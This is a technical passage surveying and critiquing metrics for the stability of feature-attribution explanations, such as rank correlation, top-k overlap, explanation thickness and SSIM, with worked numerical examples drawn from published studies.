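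No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best by RRS and ROS, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. It may have benefited from averaging over noise with the same setting, 0.05, as the noise used to perturb the continuous features.

The median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every method. This comparison is hard to interpret because a percentage change in the input, a percentage change in a hidden layer and a distance between logits are not on a common scale. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that RRS and ROS capture the model's behaviour better than RIS. The argument for RRS is sound in cases like the alarm model, but the experiments do not test it, because they include no case in which the correct amount of change in the explanation is known. Logistic regression has no separate hidden layer, so Agarwal and colleagues used the output of the linear layer, which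 makes RRS and ROS two ways of scaling the same change.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a software benchmark for explanations of tabular models, soon included RRS and ROS. The older Lipschitz measures remain in use, although the paper described them as superseded.

### Local Surrogate Stability

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, start from the same complaint, but they do not measure the distance between maps at all. They treat the map at $x$ as a slope and extend the model's output from $x$ in a straight line:

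$$E_x(u) = g(x) + \phi(x)^\top (u - x),$$

where $g$ is the logit of the class predicted for $x$. They build a second line from the perturbed input $x'$ and compare the two at the midpoint $m = (x + x')/2$. Local Surrogate Stability (LSS) is the largest gap, relative to the distance between the inputs:

$$\text{LSS}(x) = \max_{\|x - x'\|_2 < \epsilon} \frac{|E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

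Lower is better. Two maps can differ a lot and still score well, provided the lines meet.

Substituting the midpoint into the formula shows what the score measures:

$$|E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m)| = \left| \tfrac12\big(\phi(x) + \phi(x')\big)^\top (x' - x) - \big(g(x') - g(x)\big) \right|.$$

The formula adds the two maps instead of subtracting one from the other. The gap is the error from using the average of the two maps to predict the change in output. In the alarm model the two maps cancel, so the predicted change is 0. The actual change is also 0, so the pair gets a perfect score even though every entry of the map changes sign.

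A constant map does not automatically get a perfect LSS. Take a model with one feature, $g(x) = 3x$, and a map that always gives that feature a score of 1. Its Lipschitz ratio is 0 because the map never changes. But if the input rises by 0.1, the map predicts that the output will rise by 0.1, when it actually rises by 0.3. The error is 0.2 and the LSS is 2. A map that gives the feature a score of 3, the true slope, has an LSS of 0.

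Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with two trivial maps that depend on neither the image nor the model. Fake-CAM is a 7-by-7 grid, with 0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else, enlarged to the size of the image. Their own centre-biased map, CB-CAM, has 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere. They compared these maps with seven real methods on 50 photographs, using 50 perturbed copies of each photograph. The perturbations were at most about as large as switching one pixel from white to black. Some were random, and others were adversarial, chosen to lower the logit of the predicted class.

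Both trivial maps got a perfect 0 on the Lipschitz score. On LSS, Fake-CAM, which marks nearly everything as important, was the worst of all nine, with 3.70 for random perturbations and 3.18 for adversarial ones. CB-CAM, which marks a fixed spot in the middle, scored 0.61 and 1.42. The weakest real method, FEM, which produces the same map whichever class it is explaining, scored 0.59 and 1.30. LSS therefore separates Fake-CAM clearly from the real methods, but barely separates CB-CAM from FEM.

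LSS ranked the seven real methods in the same order as two scores for local correctness, which measure how well the map at $x$ predicts the output at $x'$. Xu-Darme and colleagues interpret this as LSS linking stability and correctness. The algebra suggests a simpler interpretation: LSS is itself a score for local correctness that uses the average of two maps instead of one. It detects Fake-CAM because the map is wrong rather than unstable.

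Scale affects LSS as well, because the formula multiplies map scores by changes in pixel value. A heatmap that runs from 0 to 1 may highlight the right region and still be useless for estimating how steeply the output changes. A map of zeros predicts no change, so its LSS is the steepest change in the model's output among the perturbed inputs, which is a good score where the output is nearly flat. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and SmoothGrad had identical LSS averages, 0.00 for random and 0.59 for adversarial perturbations. This would happen if the scores in both maps were too small to predict any change, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm it.

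The score may also fail to separate methods in practice. *There is More to Attention* applied it to seven methods for vision transformers, a type of image model, using photographs of Mexican buildings. Six methods scored between 0.0019 and 0.0021, and Grad-CAM scored 0.005. The seven methods' Lipschitz scores ranged from 1.76 to 13.5.

### Output Similarity-based Robustness

A score can also allow for change in the model's behaviour by using only perturbed inputs for which the model's output stays similar. Relative stability already excludes inputs with a different predicted class. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) defend this kind of filter in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*. They argue that a map explains a particular prediction, so comparing maps across two different predictions measures the model's sensitivity rather than the explanation's stability. They leave open what effect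 a stricter filter, which would also limit the change in the model's confidence, would have.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, had proposed a limit of this sort. Let $F_y$ be the logit of the class $y$ predicted for $x$. They count $x'$ as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x'\|_2 \le \rho.$$

Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the mean distance between the map at $x$ and the maps at similar inputs:

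$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2\big].$$

This is average sensitivity with a different set of neighbours. It has no denominator that could approach zero, but the result depends on $\delta$ and on how the evaluator finds the neighbours.

Kiourti and colleagues find them by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each input, because small amounts of random noise can change the predicted class. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of $x$. Two extra terms in the generator's training objective keep the predicted class the same and control the change in the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray, so 1,000 X-rays would take about 50 hours.

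The generator finds the neighbours and determines how often each kind occurs, which in turn determines which changes in the map dominate the mean. If it learned only to imitate its training images, it would return $x$ every time, and every deterministic method would get a perfect OSR of 0. The neighbours vary because of the extra terms and because the imitation is imperfect. A different generator architecture or a longer training run could therefore change the score even if the model and the attribution method stayed the same.

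The limit on the logit is also looser than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a high $\delta$, and their example images use 5.0. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 0.999 to about 0.87. They explain that when $\delta$ is large, the effective limit is the requirement to keep the same class. Their training term, as printed, doesn't enforce the limit on the logit either, because it penalises drops smaller than $\delta$ and disappears for larger ones, which is the reverse of the definition. In practice, OSR is close to the ordinary same-class filter with an unusual source of images.

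### Well-trained and badly trained models

Kiourti and colleagues wanted a score that reflects the attribution method and not the quality of the model. To test OSR, they trained two models on each of three datasets and stopped training one of them after one or two passes through the data. The accuracies were 99.1% and 69% on MNIST digits, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. They then ranked the attribution methods for each model by OSR and by average sensitivity, which they computed using nearby training images as the neighbours.

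The methods ranked differently by average sensitivity for the two models. On MNIST, SmoothGrad and the simple gradient swapped first and second place. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last. Their ranking by OSR was the same for both models on every dataset, and Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR is more objective.

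If the order of the methods stays the same when the model changes, the score may be isolating the attribution method, or it may be responding too little to the model. Suppose the methods under test were a constant map and a map of fresh random numbers for each input. On MNIST, the constant map would have an OSR of 0, and the random map, with 784 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, would have an OSR of about 40. The order would be the same for every model and would give no information about any of them.

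Real methods can produce a milder version of this effect. OSR uses raw distances, so if one method's scores are typically ten times as large as another's, its distances will tend to be larger for any model. Scale probably does not fully explain why OSR's order stayed fixed, because average sensitivity also uses raw distances here and its order did change. But the two metrics also use different neighbours, so the experiment does not show whether the limit on the logit, the GAN images or the scale of the maps kept OSR's order fixed.

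There is also reason to doubt that attribution methods should rank in the same order of stability for every model. Compare the linear model $x_1 + x_2$ with the ReLU model $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and move the input from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.50). The output changes by at most 0.02 in either model. For the linear model, the gradient map stays the same and the Integrated Gradients map, with a baseline of zero, changes by 0.014. For the ReLU model, the gradient map changes by 1.41 and the Integrated Gradients map by 0.007. The simple gradient is therefore more stable for the linear model and Integrated Gradients for the ReLU model, so a score that ranked the two methods the same way for both models would be wrong for one of them.

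A better test would use pairs of models like these, where the correct order is known and reverses. It would also include constant and random maps as controls, scale all maps to the same length, and train several generators for each input to see how much the score varies between them.

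## Scores based on order: top-k overlap and rank correlation

A common way to avoid the scale problem of distances is to compare only the order of the features and ignore the sizes of their attribution scores. In their study of fragile saliency maps, Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation because attribution methods rank all the features by importance, and top-k overlap because users often care only about the most important ones.

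Let $S_k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features in the map at $x$. Top-k overlap, also called top-k intersection or precision@k, is the share of them that stay in the top $k$ after the perturbation:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k(x) \cap S_k(x')|}{k}.$$

Top-$k$ overlap ignores the size of the scores, the order of the top $k$ features, and the order of the features ranked below them. Two unrelated maps share on average a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ features by chance, where $d$ is the total number of features. For $k = 1{,}000$ on a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, that is about 2%.

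Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use the whole ranking and discard only the sizes. Let $R_i$ and $R'_i$ be the ranks of feature $i$ in the two maps. If no features are tied,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both maps and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Rho squares the number of places each feature moves, so a single large move costs more than several small ones. Tau counts the pairs that change order.

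Some papers report a different quantity as Kendall's correlation. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs in the same order. Without ties, a proportion $p$ corresponds to $\tau = 2p - 1$, so a reported value of 0.5 would mean no relationship if it is a proportion and a fairly strong one if it is $\tau$.

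### One example, four scores

Take a map with six features, (10, 9, 8, 1, 0.9, 0.8), and three maps that a perturbation might produce.

| Map | Scores | Euclidean distance | Top-3 overlap | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 9, 8, 0.8, 0.9, 1) | 0.28 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| B | (20, 18, 16, 2, 1.8, 1.6) | 15.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (10, 9, 1, 8, 0.9, 0.8) | 9.9 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The least stable map is B by Euclidean distance, C by top-3 overlap, and A by either rank correlation.

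In map A, the fourth and sixth features trade places. Each moves two ranks, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. The swap reverses three of the 15 pairs, so $\tau = (12 - 3)/15 = 0.60$. However, none of these features mattered much in the original map. Map B is the original doubled, and whether that counts as a change depends on how the evaluator scales the maps. Map C is the only one in which an important feature becomes unimportant. Both rank correlations fall only slightly, because the third and fourth features are neighbours in the ranking, even though their scores are 8 and 1.

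### Near-zero pixels and the cut-off

The problem with map A is much worse on real images, because most pixels in a typical saliency map have scores close to zero, and rank correlation weighs their order as heavily as the order of the highest-scoring pixels. On a 224 × 224 image, about 96% of all pairs contain no pixel from the top 1,000. If a perturbation left the top 1,000 unchanged and shuffled the rest at random, rho would be about 0.06 and tau about 0.04, even though the top-1,000 overlap would be 1.

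Top-k overlap can also be low when rank correlation is high. Suppose the top 1,000 pixels trade places with the next 1,000, each moving exactly 1,000 ranks. The overlap falls to 0, but rho is 0.9999 and tau is 0.998, since a move of 1,000 ranks is small in a list of 50,000.

Top-k overlap has a different weakness. It can change sharply when scores near the cut-off change only slightly. If the third and fourth scores are 5.01 and 5.00, a change of 0.01 in each can swap them and lower the top-3 overlap from 1 to 0.67, the same drop as in map C, where the two scores were 8 and 1. Reversing the order of the top three features does not change the overlap.

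None of these scores depends on where a pixel lies in the image. A highlighted edge that shifts by one pixel can lose most of its overlap, so Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) proposed a locality-sensitive version in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*.

### The choice of k

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that the distance between two attribution maps is a poor guide to whether their top features are the same. In their first example, the original map scores six features (savings, income, education, spouse, race and age) as (1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2). One perturbed map, (1.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2), is at a Euclidean distance of 0.58 from the original but keeps only two of the top three features (67%), because spouse replaces income. Another, (0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), is slightly farther away, at 0.60, but keeps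 all three. In a second example, with images, the nearer map keeps 36% of the top 50 pixels and the farther one 92%.

The tabular example depends on the choice of $k$, though.

| k | Overlap of the nearer map | Overlap of the farther map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% or 100% |

With $k = 1$ the result reverses, because savings is no longer the top feature in the farther map. With $k = 4$ the farther map has no definite score, because three features tie for fourth place at 0.1 and the score depends on which one the software picks. The two distances are also almost equal. The image example is stronger evidence, since the gap between 36% and 92% is much too large to be explained by the choice of cut-off.

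There is no standard value of $k$. Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 for ImageNet and 100 for CIFAR-10, while Chen, Guo and colleagues used 8 for tabular data and 50 for most of their other datasets. The overlap expected by chance depends on both $k$ and the number of features. On Chen, Guo and colleagues' version of COMPAS, which has 16 features, two unrelated maps would share half of their top eight on average. On MNIST, where $k$ is 50 and there are 784 pixels, they would share only 6%. Under their strongest attack, an ordinarily trained model kept 84% of the top features on COMPAS and 59% on MNIST. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfect overlap, these scores become 68% and 56%, which reduces the gap between the datasets from 25 percentage points to 12.

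A large $k$ can make the score almost meaningless. In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, Wang and Kong (2022) set $k$ to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 1,024 pixels. If each pixel had one score, any two sets of 1,000 would share at least 976 pixels, an overlap of 97.6%. They report an overlap of 46.7% for an ordinarily trained network, so they must have ranked the 3,072 separate colour values. Two random sets of 1,000 colour values would overlap by about 33% on average, so the network's score was not far above chance.

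### Ties and short inputs

Ties are common in some attribution maps, and they affect rank correlation most. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero. If 627 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit are black, a fairly typical share of about 80%, then 64% of all pixel pairs are tied. Wang and Kong's formula counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement, so the tau of this map with itself is 0.36.

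A common correction, tau-b, divides by the number of untied pairs instead:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{U\,U'}},$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are the numbers of untied pairs in the two maps. This restores a value of 1 for identical maps, but not for a perturbed image. Even slight noise gives the black pixels small nonzero scores and breaks the ties. If every pair that was not tied originally keeps its order, $\tau_b$ is still only 0.60.

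Ties can also come from how a method reports its results. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses Kendall's tau for individual explanations, citing its greater sensitivity to local swaps, and Spearman's rho for overall trends. In the paper's experiments, LIME reports only its top ten features, but one of the datasets has 16. If the other six are scored as zero, they tie, and which features are tied can change from one input to the next.

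Rank correlation also swings widely on short inputs. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replaced words in sentences with near-synonyms and compared the rankings of the words. They left out sentences of one or two words, partly for this reason. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers rho from 1 to 0.5 in a three-word sentence, but only to 0.998 in a 20-word sentence.

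They also set negative values of rho to 0, arguing that a negative correlation is not meaningful here and would unfairly lower the average. This hides the difference between a shuffled ranking and a reversed one. It also raises the chance level, because negative values no longer cancel out positive ones. For three words, two unrelated rankings would average 0.33 instead of 0. Their second score was the overlap between the top half of the words in each sentence, which has a chance level of about 50% at any sentence length.

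### Explanation thickness

Top-k overlap records that a feature has dropped out of the top $k$, but not how close the others came to dropping out. Chen, Guo and colleagues measure this margin with a score they call explanation thickness. Let $h_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)$ be the gap between the scores of features $i$ and $j$. The thickness of the pair is its average gap on the way from the original input to a perturbed one:

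$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big((1-t)x + t x'\big)\,dt\right].$$

The integral averages over the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and the expectation averages over perturbed inputs. Top-k thickness is the mean of $\Theta_{ij}$ over every pair with $i$ in the original top $k$ and $j$ outside it. On a 224 × 224 image with $k = 1{,}000$, these pairs are about 4% of all pairs, so the relative order of the near-zero pixels doesn't affect the score.

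An earlier version, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), began with the share of the line on which feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$. This share is easy to interpret because it lies between 0 and 1. But it is built from yes-or-no comparisons, which have no useful gradient for training, so Chen, Guo and colleagues replaced it with the average gap.

Suppose the six-feature map changes at a steady rate into map A, B or C. At the start, the top three scores average 9 and the others average 0.9, a gap of 8.1. The top-3 thickness is 8.1 for map A, 12.2 for map B and 5.8 for map C. The result for map C is consistent with top-3 overlap. For the third and fourth features alone, the gap goes from 7 to −7 and averages 0, while the earlier version gives 0.5 because the third feature scores higher than the fourth for half of the change.

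Unlike the other scores based on order, thickness depends on scale, so doubling the map raises it. It can also hide a narrow margin, because averaging over all the pairs is the same as subtracting the mean of the other features from the mean of the top $k$. A map of (15, 11, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) therefore starts with the same gap of 8.1 as the original, although its third and fourth features are only 0.1 apart. Chen, Guo and colleagues also tried a training variant that uses only $k$ pairs close to the cut-off.

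The gap also gives a guarantee. Two features cannot swap places unless the gap between them shrinks to zero, so their order is safe for any perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'} \|\nabla h_{ij}(x')\|_2}.$$

If the gap between two features' scores is 7 and never changes faster than 70 per unit of input, no perturbation shorter than 0.1 can reverse their order. The training method R2ET aims to raise this threshold by rewarding large gaps between the top features and the rest and penalising the Hessian, which controls how fast the gaps change.

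Chen, Guo and colleagues tested this with two attacks that both had to preserve the prediction. One maximised the squared Euclidean distance between the maps, and the other tried to close the gaps. On ADHD, a set of graphs with 6,555 features, the distance attack left 81% of an ordinary model's top 50 features in place, but the gap attack left only 46%. Testing with the distance attack alone would have made the model's explanations look much more stable than they were. On a set of medical images, however, the distance attack displaced more of the top features in eight of the nine models.

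They also counted how many steps an attacker needed to push the first top feature below one outside the top $k$. Across the inputs of one model trained on COMPAS, this number correlated at 0.89 with thickness and only 0.06 with the size of the Hessian. The high correlation with thickness is unsurprising, because thickness measures the margin the attacker must overcome. The low correlation with the Hessian is more informative, since several earlier defences work by reducing the Hessian alone.

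Thickness is a weaker guide to which model will keep its top features. The most stable model on each dataset also had the greatest thickness, but on BP, another graph dataset, a model with a thickness of 0.9300 kept 68.7% of its top features and one with 0.9271 kept 70.9%. (These values look like the earlier version of the score, which cannot exceed 1.)

### What attack and defence papers adopted

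Most papers on attacking attribution maps, or on training models to resist such attacks, followed Ghorbani and colleagues in using scores based on order. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) kept top-k overlap but replaced Spearman's rho with Kendall's tau. On two of their datasets, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Flower, rho often seemed too high given what they saw in the maps, and tau was consistently lower.

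Tau is usually closer to zero than rho for the same pair of rankings, so its lower values do not make it a better measure. Kamath and colleagues later reported both for Integrated Gradients maps under random noise. The averages were 0.94 for rho and 0.81 for tau on GTSRB, and 0.96 and 0.83 on Flower. They compared noise drawn separately for each image with noise shared by all images. On each of the four datasets, rho and tau gave the same result for which kind changed the maps more. Top-k overlap gave a different result only on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

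Top-k overlap and tau therefore became the usual pair, and they can lead to different conclusions. The table gives some results from Chen, Wu and colleagues. IG-NORM is one of their two methods for stabilising a network's Integrated Gradients maps. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its predictions under attack.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k overlap | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 46.6% | 0.18 |
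| Flower | Ordinary | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| Flower | Adversarial | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 59.2% | 0.62 |

With ordinary training, the maps are more fragile on Flower than on MNIST by top-k overlap, but less fragile by tau. The overlap on Flower is close to the 6% expected by chance when choosing 1,000 of 16,384 pixels. Tau can still be 0.50 because 88% of pixel pairs contain no pixel from the top 1,000, and the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues lowers the scores of the original top pixels. On MNIST, tied black pixels may account for part of the low tau.

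Chen, Wu and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently improve on adversarial training. This holds for top-k overlap, but one of the methods, IG-NORM, has a slightly worse Kendall's tau than adversarial training on Flower and Fashion-MNIST. The other, IG-SUM-NORM, beats adversarial training on both scores across all four datasets, so the broader conclusion does not depend on which score is used.

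Because researchers used the same two scores, they could easily reuse results from earlier papers. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) compared their defence with figures identical to those reported by Chen, Wu and colleagues, but one paper describes the figures as averages and the other as medians.

Results from different set-ups were not comparable even when they used the same scores. Wang and Kong retested IG-SUM-NORM on MNIST with the same $k$ of 100, but used a larger network and their own attack settings. They found an overlap of 42%, whereas Chen, Wu and colleagues had found 72%.

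Papers also optimised different quantities from the scores they reported. Rank correlation and top-k overlap stay constant until two features swap places and then jump, so they have no useful gradient, and attacks and defences have to optimise something else. Chen, Wu and colleagues penalised the sum of absolute changes in the map. Sarkar and colleagues objected that a change to a high-scoring pixel should be penalised more than an equal change elsewhere, and they weighted part of their penalty accordingly. They then evaluated the result partly with tau, which gives high-scoring pixels no extra weight.

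Wang and Kong showed that the sum of absolute changes is a poor substitute for tau, using three perturbed maps at the same distance from the original but with very different values of tau. They proposed cosine similarity instead, which measures the angle between two maps and ignores their lengths. Under certain assumptions, they proved that a perturbed map with a higher cosine similarity to the original also has a higher expected tau. The expectation is over many possible original maps, so the rule can fail for a particular one. It fails in the six-feature example, where map C has a lower cosine similarity than map A (0.80 versus 0.9998) but a higher tau (0.87 versus 0.60).

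In their experiments, adding a cosine penalty usually helped. On MNIST, it raised the overlap from 36% to 56% and tau from 0.21 to 0.45 for TRADES, a form of adversarial training, but slightly lowered both for standard adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, it slightly raised tau but slightly lowered the overlap for MART, a third form.

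## Scores that use pixel position: structural similarity and locality-sensitive overlap

Euclidean distance, top-k overlap and rank correlation all treat an image as a list of unrelated features. For example, a 224 × 224 map might have a score of 1 along a vertical line one pixel wide and 0 everywhere else. If a perturbation moves the line one column to the right, the Euclidean distance between the maps is 21.2, the overlap of the top 224 pixels is 0, and Spearman's rho is about 0. All three values are the same if the line moves 100 columns instead. A person would easily notice the 100-column shift but would probably overlook the one-column shift.

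Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps and is meant to reflect more closely what a person sees. Locality-sensitive overlap (LENS) extends top-k overlap by also counting a match when a top-k pixel in one map is close to a top-k pixel in the other.

### How structural similarity works

Researchers developed SSIM to compare encoded versions of natural images, such as a photograph before and after compression. It places a small window at the same position in both images and multiplies three factors:

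$$l = 1 - \frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{AB} + C_3}{\sigma_A\sigma_B+C_3}.$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean values in the two windows, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance. The luminance factor $l$ compares average brightness, the contrast factor $c$ compares how much the values vary, and the structure factor $s$ is close to the ordinary correlation between the two patches. With the usual choice $C_3 = C_2/2$, the last two factors combine into a single fraction:

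$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = l\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

The score for the whole image is the mean over all window positions. It is 1 for identical images and can be negative when patches vary in opposite directions. The constants prevent division by zero, and their standard values are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. For attribution maps, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses 7 × 7 windows and sets $L$ to the range of values that the map can take.

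With these settings, SSIM barely distinguishes between the two moves of the line, scoring 0.96 when the line moves one column and 0.94 when it moves 100. Both scores are high because most windows contain no part of either line, and two blank windows score 1. Windows that contain both lines score −0.16, because the lines don't coincide and the covariance is negative. If the perturbation erased the line, SSIM would be 0.97, higher than when the line moves one column.

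Although SSIM uses windows, it compares the pixels inside each window position by position. As an extreme case, *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) compares a checkerboard of single black and white pixels with its inverse, which amounts to shifting the pattern by one pixel. The two images are hard to tell apart, but the structure factor is −0.996, the lowest value it can take. The paper also mentions a variant that applies the same formula to wavelet coefficients and tolerates small shifts and rotations better.

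### The effect of the range

The constants can also determine the result. Suppose that the map values run from 0 to 1, so that $C_2 = 0.0009$, and take two patches with equal means, zero covariance and a variance of 0.0001 each. The patches have nothing in common except their average, but

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0001+0.0001+0.0009} = 0.82.$$

Multiplying both patches by ten without changing $C_2$ raises each variance to 0.01 and lowers the score to $0.0009/0.0209 = 0.04$. At the lower variance before this scaling, even two exactly opposite patches, with a correlation of −1, would score 0.64.

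The usual scaling of attribution maps can produce very low variances. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) scales every map so that its scores add up to 1, and uses SSIM to check whether an altered image has produced a chosen target map. On a 224 × 224 image, the average score is then about 0.00002. With $L = 1$, the constants would be so large compared with these values that nearly any two maps would score close to 1. Setting $L$ to the range of the map only partly prevents this, because a few pixels with very high scores can make the range wide, and the rest of the map still has low variance in comparison.

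Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, studied the same problem in climate simulations. Their rainfall data resemble a saliency map in that many values are close to zero. Lowering the 0.03 in the formula for $C_2$ to almost zero changed the SSIM between images of the original and compressed rainfall data from 0.99 to 0.75. In another test, they replaced every value in a temperature map with the map's mean, and the SSIM between the two maps was still 0.90. To fix this, they rescale the data to run from 0 to 1, sort the values into 256 levels, and use much smaller constants, which lowers the constant map's score to 0.0002.

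Removing the constants may not suit attribution maps so well, because it makes SSIM sensitive to tiny variations in unimportant areas. Rank correlation has the same problem with near-zero pixels. In effect, $C_2$ sets how large a variation must be to affect the score noticeably, so it should depend on what size of attribution score matters to the user.

SSIM can also be high when a perturbation reverses the sign of every score in a patch. Baker and colleagues note that the first factor is negative when the two means have opposite signs. The reversal makes the covariance negative too, so the product of the two factors is positive. For a patch with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, in a map that runs from −1 to 1, SSIM would be 0.91 even though all the evidence for the prediction had become evidence against it.

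### SSIM and human vision

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found little support for SSIM's reputation for matching human perception, which is its main attraction. In one of their examples, an all-black image and one brighter by 2/255 look the same to most people, but the luminance factor reduces their SSIM to 0.62. The same difference between two nearly white images leaves SSIM above 0.9999. This matters for attribution maps because much of a typical map is close to zero, where SSIM is most sensitive to a change in the average.

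There is little direct evidence on attribution maps. *SAFARI* (2022) compared SSIM with mean squared error and Pearson's correlation on pairs of original and altered maps. Pearson's correlation tracked the visible differences best and SSIM worst, while mean squared error varied greatly with the input and the image size. However, the comparison relies on visual judgement of a few examples. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM alongside rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions in their weight-randomisation test, and acknowledged that measuring human perception was still an open research problem.

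### Noise, flat maps and the direction of the test

In Adebayo and colleagues' test, a low similarity is a good result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this rewards noise. They fix the means of the two patches and assume that the covariance is not negative. The second factor of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, which leaves only $C_2$ in the numerator. The first factor is never larger than 1 in size, so for uncorrelated patches

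$$|\text{SSIM}| \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

If each patch has a variance of 0.01, the bound is 0.04. A method that returned new random numbers every time, regardless of the model, would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

Changing the metric to Spearman's rho or mean squared error does not help. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated ranks minimise Spearman's rho under the same kind of assumption, and that uncorrelated maps maximise mean squared error when each map is scaled to have an average squared score of 1. With this scaling, two uncorrelated maps with means of zero have an error of 2. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value. The researchers point out that this apparent success may only reflect how noisy gradients are in deep networks.

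Binder and colleagues found support for this suspicion in their other experiments, where they replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found the influential regions substantially better than the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients did, although Guided Backpropagation does worse in the randomisation test. They conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not use it to rank the methods that pass.

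For input stability, by contrast, higher similarity is better. Fresh noise therefore scores badly, as it should, provided that its variance is large compared with $C_2$. Flat maps score best. If a method assigns one constant score to every pixel of every input, the variances and the covariance are zero, both factors equal 1, and SSIM is exactly 1.

SSIM also favours maps that are faint but not completely flat. For two uncorrelated patches with equal means and a variance of $v$ each, SSIM is $C_2/(2v + C_2)$, which approaches 1 as $v$ shrinks. A method that produces faint maps can therefore look more stable than one that produces sharp maps, even if the faint maps change completely from one input to the next. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it ignores contrast. Two uncorrelated patches have a rho of about 0 at any variance, and rho is undefined for a constant map because all its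 pixels are tied. But a non-constant map that is the same for every input, such as a bright spot in the centre, gets a perfect score from both metrics.

### How locality-sensitive overlap works

Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap makes attribution maps look more fragile than they are. Their alternative counts a pixel as matched if it lies near a top pixel of the other map. Let $S_k$ and $T_k$ be the sets of top $k$ pixels in the original and perturbed maps, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within a window of $(2w+1) \times (2w+1)$ pixels centred on a member of $S$. Then

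$$\text{LENS precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS recall} = \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

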